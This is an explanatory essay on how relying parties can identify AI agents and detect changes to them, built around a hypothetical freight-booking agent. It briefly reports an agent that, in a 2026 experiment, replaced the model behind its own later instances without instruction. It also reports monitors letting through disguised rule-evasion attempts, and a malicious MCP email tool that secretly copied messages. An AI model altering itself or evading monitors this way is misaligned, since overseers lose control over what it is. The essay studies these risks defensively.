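A cryptographic key can do the same job as a registry entry. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which people prove their identity to the government once, then link each of their agents to that identity by registering the agent's public key. Others use this key to check the agent's signatures. Each new agent needs its own key and link. Since the link connects a key to a person, an owner who replaced the agent's model and code but kept the key would still have the same registered agent.

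### The exact software

A signature proves only that someone had the key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't establish which program is running or who is operating it. An owner could replace the program and keep signing with the same key. The paper therefore makes the program itself the agent's identity.

The method relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files of any length. Changing one character of a file produces an unrelated hash. The agent's identifier combines a fingerprint of its program, a hash of its security settings, the ID of the user responsible for it and a readable name. At each step, the agent's software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular program produced an output but does not reveal the program or its private data. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so checking the latest proof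 checks the whole sequence, and nobody can reorder the steps or substitute a different program partway through. A face scan at the start links the run to the registered user.

Other researchers also want to bind code to people. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, from the same university group, argue that registration alone is inadequate when code can change afterwards. They would bind together the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain record of accountability. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an identity card, signed by a central registry, that records who developed the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and in what setting. An agent keeps its identity when its key is replaced, but its identifier derives partly from the code package, so new code presumably makes a new agent. Their life cycle for agents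 includes a step for replacing keys but doesn't cover code changes.

This test appeals to a relying party because the owner can't quietly redefine anything. If a certifier examined the freight agent in January and the fingerprint of the running program still matches in June, the program is the same, whatever the freight company says. Change (c), the one-line edit behind the early confirmations, would show up at once.

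Unfortunately, every other edit would too. A hash has the same weakness as the exact-copy programs in the prisoner's dilemma, so both the tidying in change (b) and a security fix make a new agent. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem with a function that updates an agent's blockchain account and records the new version, for about a quarter of the computing charge of a new registration. In effect, the agent then has two identities, a hash that changes with the code and an account that persists.

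The fingerprint can also stay the same when something important has changed. If the freight agent calls a model on OpenAI's servers, Lin and colleagues can prove that a reply came from those servers, but not which model wrote it. usize (2025), an engineer who works on identity tools for agents, argues in *What Makes Agents “Different”?* that an agent should be identified by the components that affect its behaviour rather than by the code that holds it together, because switching to another agent framework shouldn't change behaviour much if the possible steps stay the same. usize recommends recording the model version, prompt template, tool list and a hash of the context. This handles changes (a) and (b) better than a fingerprint of the program does. However, the harmful line in change (c) was in the code that holds the agent together, which is a reason not to disregard that code entirely.

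### System and instance identifiers

Chan and colleagues split an identifier into two parts, in the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and each instance has its own second part. If the underlying model changes, the system identifier should change too, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 count as different systems. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on extra data, also leads to a new system identifier, linked to the old one.

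The rules for instances are more tentative. If a user saves a session and reloads it later, Chan and colleagues suggest that the session keep its identifier, because its past incidents and context may still help explain its behavior. They would also accept a new identifier that links to the original.

When a booking goes wrong, the two halves help the freight company work out whether the fault is in the system or only in the importer's instance. If it's in the system, other customers may have the same trouble. The links also reduce the drawbacks of a strict rule, because an investigator can follow them back through earlier versions to trace an agent's history even after it gets a new identifier.

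All this depends on what the deployer can see and records. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, the deployer loses the link to the earlier instance. The documents an identifier refers to can also go out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

The scheme also focuses on the model. Chan and colleagues treat the system prompt as information an ID might include, and their rules for assigning identifiers don't cover edits to the code around the model. Changes (b) and (c) would probably leave both halves of the identifier unchanged. Change (a) would give the importer's instance a new full identifier, even if every note about the importer carried over and the agent booked exactly as before.

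### A governed lineage

Zhao and Zhao take the opposite view of the model. For them, the agent at time $t$ is

$$P_t = (I_t,\, M_t,\, B_t),$$

where $I_t$ is the identity record, $M_t$ the memory, including unfinished work, and $B_t$ the body of code, prompts, tools and policies. If the owner replaces only what lies outside the formula, such as the model, the outer program that runs it or the chat accounts through which people reach the agent, the identity record and body must keep the same version. The memory may grow, but it has to continue from what was there before.

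Zhao and Zhao list six conditions, which they call invariants, for a valid migration:

1. The agent keeps its identity record and its traceable ancestry, and any update to the identity record follows declared rules.
2. Memory and unfinished work carry on from their recorded history, with no silent reset.
3. The new setting runs the same version of the body, unless the owner has separately approved a new one.
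4. Among cooperating copies, at most one has the authority to continue as the agent.
5. Any gain or loss of capability in the new setting is visible, and nobody passes it off as a change of identity.
6. The names of the new model, host or chat account don't overwrite the agent's own identity.

(The sixth is easy to overlook. A freshly started model may give its own product name when someone asks who it is.)

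The migration has six steps. If the freight company moves the importer's agent to a new model on a new server, it first stops accepting new bookings and raises a counter, so that the system rejects work from any copy still using the old number. It then saves a checkpoint with the pending bookings and the versions of the identity record, memory and body. Next it checks that the saved files are sound and that the new setup can do what the work requires. It connects the agent to the new model and credentials, then loads the memory. Finally, it tests the result and resumes the same bookings under a new number. The old copy has to stay locked even if its server reconnects.

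Zhao and Zhao tried this on an agent that already had a long-term memory. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved its chats from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, memory, body version and 22 old task numbers survived. In a separate study, they moved newly created agents from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All six planned round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another run, they killed the process partway through. The task resumed from its checkpoint and finished once, and the software rejected a late reply from the interrupted attempt.

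These results show that the records can survive a move, but the tasks were simple. In the Muse study, an agent had to add three numbers, multiply the total and remember two markers, with a human operator relaying messages to Muse. Zhao and Zhao write that their results "do not establish behavioral equivalence". An agent could pass every check and still choose different carriers than it did before the move.

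A lineage is most useful to someone who wants to know where an agent came from. It lets the importer keep its history when a developer retires a model. But an owner can approve a bad revision as easily as a good one, so changes (b) and (c) both become properly authorised new versions of the same agent's body. It may also be unclear what belongs to the body. If the freight company had bought its confirmation feature as part of another firm's framework, the same harmful line might have arrived as part of a new outer program, which Zhao and Zhao count as replaceable.

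### A signed boundary

Some agents change because their owners want them to learn. ASPIRE, a robotics system from NVIDIA, writes its own skills and keeps those that pass testing, which raised its success on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses ASPIRE to argue that identity has to rest on something other than the parts that learn. A fingerprint of the agent's weights is out of date after its first update in the field. A name alone stays valid through any change, but only because it certifies nothing about the agent.

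Qin and colleagues' alternative is a boundary contract, a machine-readable document that sets out the agent's purpose, what it must never do, how much authority it has, which capabilities, kinds of memory and bodies it may have, who may update it and how auditors can check it. The agent's identity is a hash of this document. They call the contract a commitment, though it mostly limits what the agent may do and doesn't promise the warehouse that a truck will come.

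The agent can learn and add skills inside the boundary without asking anyone. The system logs these changes and the hash stays the same. The operator must sign any change that widens the boundary, including new authority, a new type of effect, a new body or a new model supplier. The signature puts a new hash on a public log.

To enforce the contract, a separate program, called a monitor, intercepts each action and works out what the action would read, write, change or spend. Qin and colleagues tested several monitors on 32 disguised attempts to get around the rules. A monitor that judged actions by their names let through 75% of the attempts. Two that looked for forbidden text or file paths let through 50% and 25%, and one that traced what each action touched as it ran let through none. The guarantee holds only if the monitor judges effects correctly. Qin and colleagues say monitors that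 do this exist for restricted sets of actions. They also say that building one for unrestricted actions is an unsolved problem, and that in general no program can decide what every other program will do.

This approach makes most sense for authority. An enforced limit can rule out the possibility that an agent has picked up some power it has yet to use, which months of good conduct can't do. But relying parties have an obvious gap in their protection because the operator holds the signing key. The freight company can sign any widening of the agent's limits without the consent of the importer or the warehouse. Qin and colleagues also warn that operators may sign by habit if requests come too often, and that a contract with very loose limits achieves little.

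A change to an agent can also harm relying parties without widening the agent's limits. If a new version of the model handled refrigerated containers badly, the importer's fish would spoil even though the agent stayed within its limits. The evidence is also preliminary. Qin and colleagues developed the systems they describe, and they know of no test that has followed one agent through its whole life under such a contract.

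### The four changes compared

The table applies each kind of record to the freight agent. "Same" means the record would still identify the agent as the one the relying parties knew.

| What has to stay constant | (a) New model | (b) 10,000 lines tidied | (c) Early confirmation | (d) Months of notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry entry or key | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Exact software | New if the hashed files contain or name the model, otherwise same | New | New | Same, unless the hash covers memory |
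| System and instance identifiers | New system identifier | Probably same | Probably same | Same |
| Governed lineage | Same agent, after a valid migration | Same agent, new version of the body | Same agent, new version of the body | Same agent, longer memory |
| Signed boundary | New hash if the supplier is new, otherwise same | Same | Same, unless the contract says when the agent may confirm | Same |

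The proposals disagree about change (a) because they draw the edge of the agent in different places. Chan and colleagues treat the model as the core of the system, while Zhao and Zhao treat it as something the agent runs on. Under a signed boundary, the answer depends on who supplies the model. The exact-software result is the least satisfactory because it depends on where the model runs, which makes no visible difference to the warehouse. If the freight company keeps the model's weights inside its own software package, replacing them makes a new agent. If it switches between the same two models over the internet, and the hashed files don't name them, the agent stays the same.

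Changes (b) and (c) get the same result in every row, apart from the exception for a well-written contract, even though one is harmless and the other costs the warehouse money on every booking. An exact fingerprint catches the harmful change only because it flags every change. If the freight company released new code every week and one release in the year weakened its confirmations, the warehouse would get 51 false alarms and one real one, and it might stop checking before the real one came.

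The importer and the warehouse could ask the freight company to add a rule that the agent may send "confirmed" only after a carrier has accepted. The monitor would then check for the carrier's acceptance before releasing each confirmation. This would block the early messages and let the tidied code pass, but only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand.

Change (d) doesn't count as a new agent in any row, although Choi and colleagues found that a work history can carry habits from one model to another. Adding the memory to the hash would overcorrect, because the agent would become new after every booking. Chan and colleagues mention a possible middle course, in which an identifier refers to an instance only as it operated between two times. The importer could then distinguish January's agent from June's without deciding that either had ceased to exist.

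### Copies and forks

Each change so far has left only one agent that could be the original. Suppose instead that the freight company sells its sea freight business to one buyer and its trucking business to another. Each buyer receives a complete copy of the importer's agent, with the same model, instructions, code and memory. Both paid for it and want to keep serving the importer, and neither copy is closer to the original.

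Two copies of an agent can't both be numerically identical to the old agent, because they would then be identical to each other, yet one can book a truck while the other sits idle. Someone can say that neither is the original, or pick one by a rule, but examining the copies more closely won't settle which, if either, is the original.

Under ERC-8004, only one buyer can keep the agent's name, because there is only one token to hand over. The other buyer has to register again and gets a new number with no history. The registration file can list entries for the agent on other blockchains, but Xiong and colleagues note that nobody verifies these links. Who keeps the name therefore depends only on which buyer received the token.

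Hashes have the opposite problem. Two exact copies of an agent have the same program fingerprint, and two copies of one boundary contract have the same hash unless the contract names the individual agent. Lin and colleagues' identifier includes the responsible user, so the two buyers' copies would have different identifiers, but a second copy that the original owner ran in secret would have the same identifier as the first. Zou and colleagues rely on a private key that never leaves protected storage, so someone who copied the files without the key couldn't sign as the agent.

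If the two buyers followed Chan and colleagues' rule for branching conversations, neither copy would be the original and both would keep a documented past. That seems the fairest way to describe two equal claims, but the importer still wouldn't know which copy may finish yesterday's booking.

Zhao and Zhao argue that copying an agent's memory doesn't copy its authority. The owner can promote one copy as the successor, run several under a declared policy, or fork one into a new agent. Their safeguards work only on copies that follow the rules, so the carriers and other outside services have to block any copy that someone runs with its own working passwords. Zhao and Zhao leave open how to merge the memories of copies that have diverged.

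Relying parties benefit from asking what each copy would inherit. Both copies can safely know that the importer prefers morning deliveries, and both must keep its prices confidential, since both now hold them. But if the importer had allowed the old agent to spend $20,000 a month and each copy kept that permission, the combined limit would double to $40,000 without anyone deciding to raise it. The importer granted the authority, so the importer should say which copy keeps it or how to divide it.

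### Which record for which purpose

For billing, it is usually enough that the registry entry or account stays the same. The importer wants one running account through every upgrade, and a new identifier after each code release would split the invoices across identifiers. The importer still has to check who gets paid. ERC-8004 clears the wallet address from the entry when the token is transferred, so an importer that checks the entry before paying is less likely to send money to the former owner.

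Suppose an agent makes a bad booking in March, and it comes to light in June, after two upgrades. To assign blame, an investigator needs to know which instance made the booking, which version was running and who was responsible at the time. The investigator can find the instance from its identifier and the version from its lineage. Finding who was responsible requires a link to a person or firm, though that link needn't be public. In the Chinese system, the Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a real person, and a separate body can match the same number to an agent, so tracing an agent to a named person requires both bodies.

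A carrier deciding whether to let the freight agent into its booking system mostly needs to know what the agent may do, so a signed boundary is naturally suited to controlling access. The identity card that Zou and colleagues propose likewise includes the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use, and any agent it delegates to can receive only part of that set. The exact software version is worth adding to the boundary where a mistake would be very damaging and someone has approved that particular version. A customs system might reasonably refuse every new version until a reviewer has looked at it, because delaying a harmless update does less damage than admitting a dangerous one.

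The warehouse cares about predicting what the agent will do, and all five are weak at this. A detailed record of the model, prompt, tools, code and memory can show that something changed and where to look. The warehouse could ask for a narrower record, a fingerprint of only the code that sends confirmations. The fingerprint would change with (c) and stay the same through most of the tidying, but it would also stay the same if a new model started choosing less reliable carriers. Someone has to test how the agent behaves to find out whether a confirmed truck is still as likely to arrive.

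## Finding out that another party's agent has changed

A record of an agent helps the warehouse only if somebody updates it when the agent changes and the warehouse sees the update in time. In 2025, OpenAI changed a model, Anthropic changed the systems that run its models, and the developer of an email tool changed the tool. People were relying on these products at the time, and most of those people found out about the changes afterwards.

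### Three changes in 2025

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of the GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, under the old name. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. Staff monitored the model over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a user could have talked to the old version, the new version, the new version with an edited prompt, and then the old version again, all under the same name.

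OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it made no announcement beforehand, and its release notes gave few details. It published an official explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the following week, after withdrawing the update. Before the release, standard tests had looked good and a small trial group of users had liked the new version, but a few expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, and it went ahead with the release.

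Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that run its Claude models unintentionally made them worse. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third appeared after engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word, which exposed an old bug that sometimes threw out the most probable word.

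Only a small percentage of requests went to the wrong kind of server, but about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent there, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. Customers who reached the same model through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, with at most 0.18% of requests misrouted. Two firms could therefore have bought the same model under the same name and had quite different experiences of it.

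Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones until late that month. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic adjustment. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted the company's notice about the Sonnet 4 faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began. The incident page, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), linked to the full explanation on 17 September.

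The change to the email tool was deliberate. The tool, postmark-mcp, was available on npm, a public library of software packages, and let AI agents send messages through the email delivery service Postmark. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting agents to tools.) According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to a server the developer controlled. Postmark was not involved, and the developer had been impersonating the company from the start.

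Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. That estimate is shaky because Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts downloads at just over 1,600 before the package disappeared from npm. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this didn't remove the copies already on people's machines.

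| Change | Who could have known at the time | When the public could read about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, from 24 April | OpenAI knew it had released a new version, but not how badly it behaved. Users could see odd answers, but not the cause. | Official explanation the following week |
| Faults in running Claude, from 5 August | Anthropic's engineers knew what they had deployed, but not its effect. Users could see worse answers. | Sonnet 4 faults by 9 September, full account on 17 September |
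| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, released 17 September | The developer knew everything. Anyone who compared the code with the previous version could have found the new line. | By 26 September, the date of OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws |

Only the developer of postmark-mcp could have told people how the change would affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have announced that they were making changes, and when, but they didn't know the changes would do harm. A rule requiring owners to announce harmful changes would therefore not have covered either company's change. If owners had to announce every change, users would at least have had a date to compare with when their problems began.

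Firms further down the chain had even less information. If the freight agent had run on Sonnet 4 that August, the freight company would have seen the usual model name in its settings, and the warehouse might have seen only some missing trucks. The owner may not even have started the change. In a 2026 experiment, an agent replaced the model behind its own later instances without anyone telling it to.

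### Dated model names and signed manifests

The simplest disclosure is a model name with a date in it. OpenAI offered developers GPT-4o as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which was one fixed version, and as chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. If the freight company uses a name like chatgpt-4o-latest, its agent can get a different model overnight without anyone at the company editing a setting. With a dated name, the model normally changes only when the company chooses to switch or the developer retires the old version.

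A dated model name is still only the developer's promise that the model will stay fixed. The promise doesn't cover the servers and software that run the model, where Anthropic's faults occurred, or the agent's prompt, tools and orchestration code. The warehouse also can't see which model name the freight company uses.

A manifest, which is a list of the agent's parts, covers more. The owner signs it with a cryptographic key so that others can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Here is an invented manifest for the freight agent before and after change (c), the one-line edit that made the agent confirm bookings early.

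| Entry | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | freight-model-2026-03-01 | freight-model-2026-03-01 |
| System prompt (hash) | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Email tool | version 1.0.15, hash 52b8… | version 1.0.15, hash 52b8… |
| Orchestration code (hash) | a03f… | d912… |
| Policy | Confirms only after a carrier accepts | Confirms only after a carrier accepts |

The new code hash shows the warehouse that the code has changed, but the harmless tidying in change (b) would also have produced a new hash. The policy entry is more useful because it describes what the warehouse relies on, though it is false after change (c). A signature can't prevent a false entry, but it lets the warehouse prove in a dispute that the freight company made the statement.

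The registration file that agents publish under *ERC-8004* has no standard entry for the model or the prompt. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called the missing model entry a big gap, since agents can behave very differently depending on which model they use.

Owners can list a prompt without revealing it, but a plain hash may not be enough. Suppose a rival already knows most of the freight agent's prompt and wants to learn which carrier it prefers. The rival can write out the prompt once for each of fifty carriers, hash all fifty versions and see which one matches. To stop this, the freight company adds a long random string $r$ and publishes

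$$h = H(r \,\Vert\, \text{prompt}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ means joining the two texts end to end. The rival can't test its guesses without $r$. If a dispute arises later, the company gives $r$ and the prompt to an arbitrator, who recomputes $h$ and can tell whether this is the prompt the company listed.

In the postmark-mcp case, a manifest would have shown the change from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16, but so did the version number on npm. Earlier updates had been harmless, so someone had to read what was new in this one. Koi reports that its own software flagged the release automatically, though Koi sells that software. *ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes a public registry of agent tools that stores a hash with each registration. The hash would expose a malicious update only if it covered the tool's code; if it covered only the description, the tool could start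 copying emails without changing the hash.

### Public logs

An owner can replace a signed manifest, or show one manifest to the importer and another to the warehouse. Public append-only logs are meant to prevent both. Anyone can read such a log and the owner can add to it, but nobody can remove or alter an old entry without readers being able to tell. Web browsers already use logs like this to catch fraudulent website certificates.

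The usual design is a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. To prove that a manifest is in a log of $N$ entries, the operator supplies about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or 20 for a log of a million entries. The warehouse combines them with the manifest's hash and checks that the result matches the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Readers can compare roots to find out whether the operator has shown them different logs.

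A blockchain can do much the same job. Quicknode explains that the ERC-8004 registry emits a public event whenever an owner changes the address of an agent's description, recording the new address and who made the change. The old addresses stay readable. But *AI Agent Metadata on IPFS*, published by RNWY, which sells a service that tracks such histories, points out that an owner who hosts the description on an ordinary web server can rewrite the file without changing its address, leaving no trace on the blockchain. Owners can make such edits detectable by storing the file on a network such as IPFS, which derives each file's address from its contents. Any edit then produces a new address, which the owner has to post.

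The main weakness of a log is that it contains only what people put in it. If the freight company makes change (c) and logs nothing, the warehouse will see no sign of the change. But if owners log every release, even a bare timestamp is useful. If more trucks than usual fail to arrive from 12 June, and the log shows a release on 11 June, the warehouse knows to ask about that release. Anthropic had the equivalent information in August 2025 and still took a while to match the complaints to the change, so someone has to routinely compare the log with reported problems.

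### Proof from secure hardware

Attestation addresses the problem of a false manifest, because the evidence comes from the machine that runs the agent and not from its owner's word. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or tamper with, as long as the hardware has no flaw. The check goes roughly like this:

1. The processor loads the freight agent's software into the protected area and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
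2. The warehouse's software sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The warehouse's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one in the manifest.

The random number stops the freight company from replaying an answer it recorded last month. If everything matches, the warehouse knows that this software was loaded on genuine hardware and that the answer is recent.

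Attestation doesn't show how software behaves. On a server running postmark-mcp 1.0.16, it would have confirmed that the tool was running exactly as its developer had published it, including the malicious line. The bug at Anthropic that discarded probable words came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The attestation measurement could have been identical both times.

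For the freight agent, attestation would reveal changes (b) and (c) even if the company didn't update its manifest. It would reveal change (a), the new model, only if the model ran inside the protected area or its developer also offered attestation. The measurement normally excludes the notes that build up in change (d), because they are data added after the software has loaded.

### Certificates that someone can withdraw

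The warehouse doesn't have the staff to compare measurements and read code, but it could rely on a certifier, who examines the agent and signs a certificate naming the version and the tests it passed. If the agent then changes, the certifier revokes the certificate, and the warehouse's software detects the revocation the next time it checks. The warehouse doesn't need access to the prompt or the code, and a revocation is harder to overlook than one more line in a log.

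The warehouse learns of a change through revocation only after the certifier has heard about it, so a certificate may still be valid simply because the freight company hasn't reported the change. Certifiers can reduce this risk by issuing certificates that expire after 24 hours and renewing them only after a fresh attestation. An ordinary software change then needs no revocation. The warehouse must also decide what to do when it can't reach the certifier. If it assumes the certificate has been revoked, a network fault could leave it with no staff for trucks that do arrive. If it carries on as normal, an owner who wants to hide a change has a reason to block the check.

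A revocation should also come with a reason. Certifiers may withdraw a certificate because someone stole the agent's key, a bill went unpaid, or the agent now confirms bookings early, but the warehouse needs to cut its shifts only in the last case.

Blockchain registries for agents differ in how they handle this. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* notes that the standard doesn't prescribe a way to revoke keys. A draft from Concordium, which adapts the standard to its own blockchain, lets a registry revoke an agent and logs each revocation. ERC-8004 includes a registry for outside checks, in which a validator posts a score from 0 to 100 and can post a new one later. But only the agent's owner or its authorised operator can request a check, so the warehouse couldn't order one after hearing a rumour.

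### Announcing a change before it happens

All of these methods can leave the warehouse learning about a change once it is already in effect. Cyberpaisa, in *ERC-8172*, proposes an optional extension to ERC-8004 that would announce some changes in advance. The concern behind it is that an agent can pass a check and then switch to a different service address or configuration immediately. Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*, describes how an update would work:

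1. The owner submits the address of the agent's new description by calling a function named `setAgentURIWithCooldown`.
2. The registry stores the new address without using it yet. It adds a waiting period to the current block number (a blockchain grows in blocks, which arrive every 12 seconds on Ethereum's main network) and publishes an event with the old address, the new address and the block at which the change can take effect.
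3. During the wait, anyone can read the new description and compare it with the old one. The owner can cancel, which produces another public event.
4. After the wait, anyone can call `applyPendingChange`, and the registry switches to the new address.

When Antoine wrote in March 2026, the ERC-8172 proposal was still an open request, waiting for one last review by an editor of Ethereum's standards. Antoine wrongly says that ERC-8004 gives no notification when a description changes. Its registry already publishes the events that Quicknode describes, so ERC-8172 would add only the wait.

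The right length for the wait depends on who needs it. Antoine's example is 300 blocks, or about an hour. Suppose the warehouse's managers read messages from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and the freight company queues a change just after 5 on a Friday. With a one-hour wait, the change takes effect that evening, and the warehouse plans its weekend and Monday shifts on weaker confirmations. The wait would have to last 65 hours, or 19,500 blocks, to give the managers an hour on Monday morning. The importer wants a week's notice, or 50,400 blocks, of any change in how the agent chooses carriers. In Antoine's outline, a registry has one waiting period for all its agents, so it can't easily suit both.

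The proposal sets no minimum wait, so a registry could choose zero. It could also allow immediate updates if it publishes an event recording that the owner skipped the wait. The scheme does not cover other fields in the agent's entry.

A more serious problem for the warehouse is that ERC-8172 delays changes to the agent's description, not to the agent itself. The freight company could make all four of the test changes on its own servers without touching the registry, so no event would appear there. The delay becomes useful if the warehouse combines it with the other methods. The freight company would put its manifest in the description, at an address derived from the contents. Secure hardware would hold the key that signs confirmations and let only software with a particular measurement use it. The warehouse would then accept a confirmation only if that measurement matched the manifest currently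 in force. If the freight company installed new code early, the warehouse would reject its confirmations until the wait was over. This would cover changes (b) and (c), but it would also delay the tidied code.

Antoine suggests two further uses. A client's software could refuse work from an agent whose description changed partway through a job, and platforms could stop sending new jobs to any agent with a change pending. Both are cautious, but the owner is penalized for giving notice. If the freight company loses three days of bookings when it queues an update, its engineers will look for ways to make changes outside the queue. A milder response, such as asking for a second confirmation on expensive bookings, would give them less reason to avoid it.

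### What owners have reason to keep secret

The freight company can fairly object to publishing everything. Its prompt may contain the prices it has negotiated with carriers, and its method of ranking carriers may be what customers pay for. Randomised hashes protect the text, and a certifier can read the original under a confidentiality agreement. Competitors can still learn about a business decision from a manifest that names a new model supplier, and a log of every release shows them how fast the company is working.

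User privacy is a stronger objection, especially for change (d). The agent's notes contain the importer's complaints, routes and suppliers. Even a log of hashes would let a rival count the importer's shipments, because a new hash would appear after every booking. The importer should be able to read these notes, but the warehouse has no claim to them. Anthropic's trouble in finding its faults shows that privacy can also make safety harder to ensure, though most users would probably still want it.

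Security fixes create the sharpest conflict over timing. If the freight company discovered that its email tool was copying messages to a stranger, a 65-hour wait would expose another 65 hours of messages. Announcing an ordinary fix in advance can also show attackers where the flaw is. But a delay before installation would have helped against the same attack. OSV's entry on postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the malicious release, so a company that waited ten days before installing any new version of a tool, and checked public warnings first, would have avoided it. A sensible rule is to let owners remove a tool or patch a flaw at once, as long as they log the change and explain it when the danger has passed. A certifier can count these emergencies, and an owner who declares one every week should have to justify them.

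Owners are poor judges of which changes matter. OpenAI thought its April update was too subtle to announce, and one lesson it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. Owners also say, reasonably, that nobody wants a notice about every renamed variable, so it seems better to log every change automatically, where software can read it, and to message people only when a change affects something they have said they rely on.

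For the freight agent, that could lead to the following arrangement, whether the company adopts it voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

| What the freight company discloses | Who receives it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which part of the shared software changed, with a new hash | Anyone, through a public log | At the time of the change |
| A change in when the agent confirms bookings | The importer and the warehouse, which tells its staffing agency | At least 65 hours before |
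| A new model, or a new way of choosing carriers | The importer, and the warehouse if it asks | A week before |
| The text of the prompt and the code | The certifier, in confidence | At each examination |
| The agent's notes about the importer | The importer only | On request |
| An urgent security fix | Anyone, through the log | At once, with details later |

The arrangement still relies on someone at the freight company recognising what kind of change they are making. The engineer who made change (c) may have thought of it as a speed improvement, which it partly was for the importer. If so, the change would appear in the public log as a new hash for the orchestration code, and the warehouse would get no message.

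## Testing how far an agent's behaviour has moved

Even if nobody tells the warehouse about change (c), the early confirmation, it can compare its list of confirmations with its record of which trucks came. From this it can work out whether the agent has changed in the way the warehouse cares about, but the list has to be surprisingly long.

### How many bookings it takes

Suppose the warehouse compares bookings from before and after a certain date. Of the earlier confirmed trucks, 2% failed to arrive, and the warehouse wants to detect a rise to 5%. It might mistake a run of bad luck for a change. The significance level is the risk of this error that the tester accepts, usually 5%. The warehouse might also miss a real rise. The test's power is the chance of detecting one, and 80% is a common target.

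Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two failure rates and $\bar p$ for their average. The number of bookings the warehouse needs from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.960 comes from the significance level, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.960 standard deviations of its middle. The 0.842 comes from the power, because 80% of the curve lies below that point. For rates of 2% and 5%,

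$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.2599 + 0.842 \times 0.2590)^2}{0.03^2} \approx \frac{0.529}{0.0009} \approx 588.$$

So the warehouse needs roughly 590 bookings from each version. At 20 confirmed trucks a day, the new version's bookings take about 29 working days to collect. The warehouse used to gain $20 a booking and now loses $10, so by then it is $17,640 worse off than if nothing had changed.

If the warehouse has years of records and can treat the old 2% as known, it needs only about 230 new bookings. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Telling 2% from 4%, the warehouse's break-even point, takes 1,141 bookings per version, and telling 2% from 3% takes 3,826. Somebody therefore has to decide what size of difference matters before anyone can plan a test.

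The formula also assumes that each truck's arrival is independent of the others, but a storm can stop a whole day's trucks. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of trucks in a day and $r$ is how strongly their failures are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 20 trucks and a modest $r$ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the warehouse needs about 1,150 bookings per version.

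### Comparing two piles of text

The warehouse learns very little from each booking, because a truck either comes or doesn't. The agent's written replies contain much more information, and a tester can collect hundreds of them in an afternoon. The tester can then use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether companies that sell access to a language model were running the one they advertised.

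Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain the method and try to defeat it. It starts with a measure of similarity, $k$, which counts the positions at which two texts contain the same token (a word or part of a word). If $x$ and $x'$ are two outputs from the first source, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the second, the distance between the sources is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

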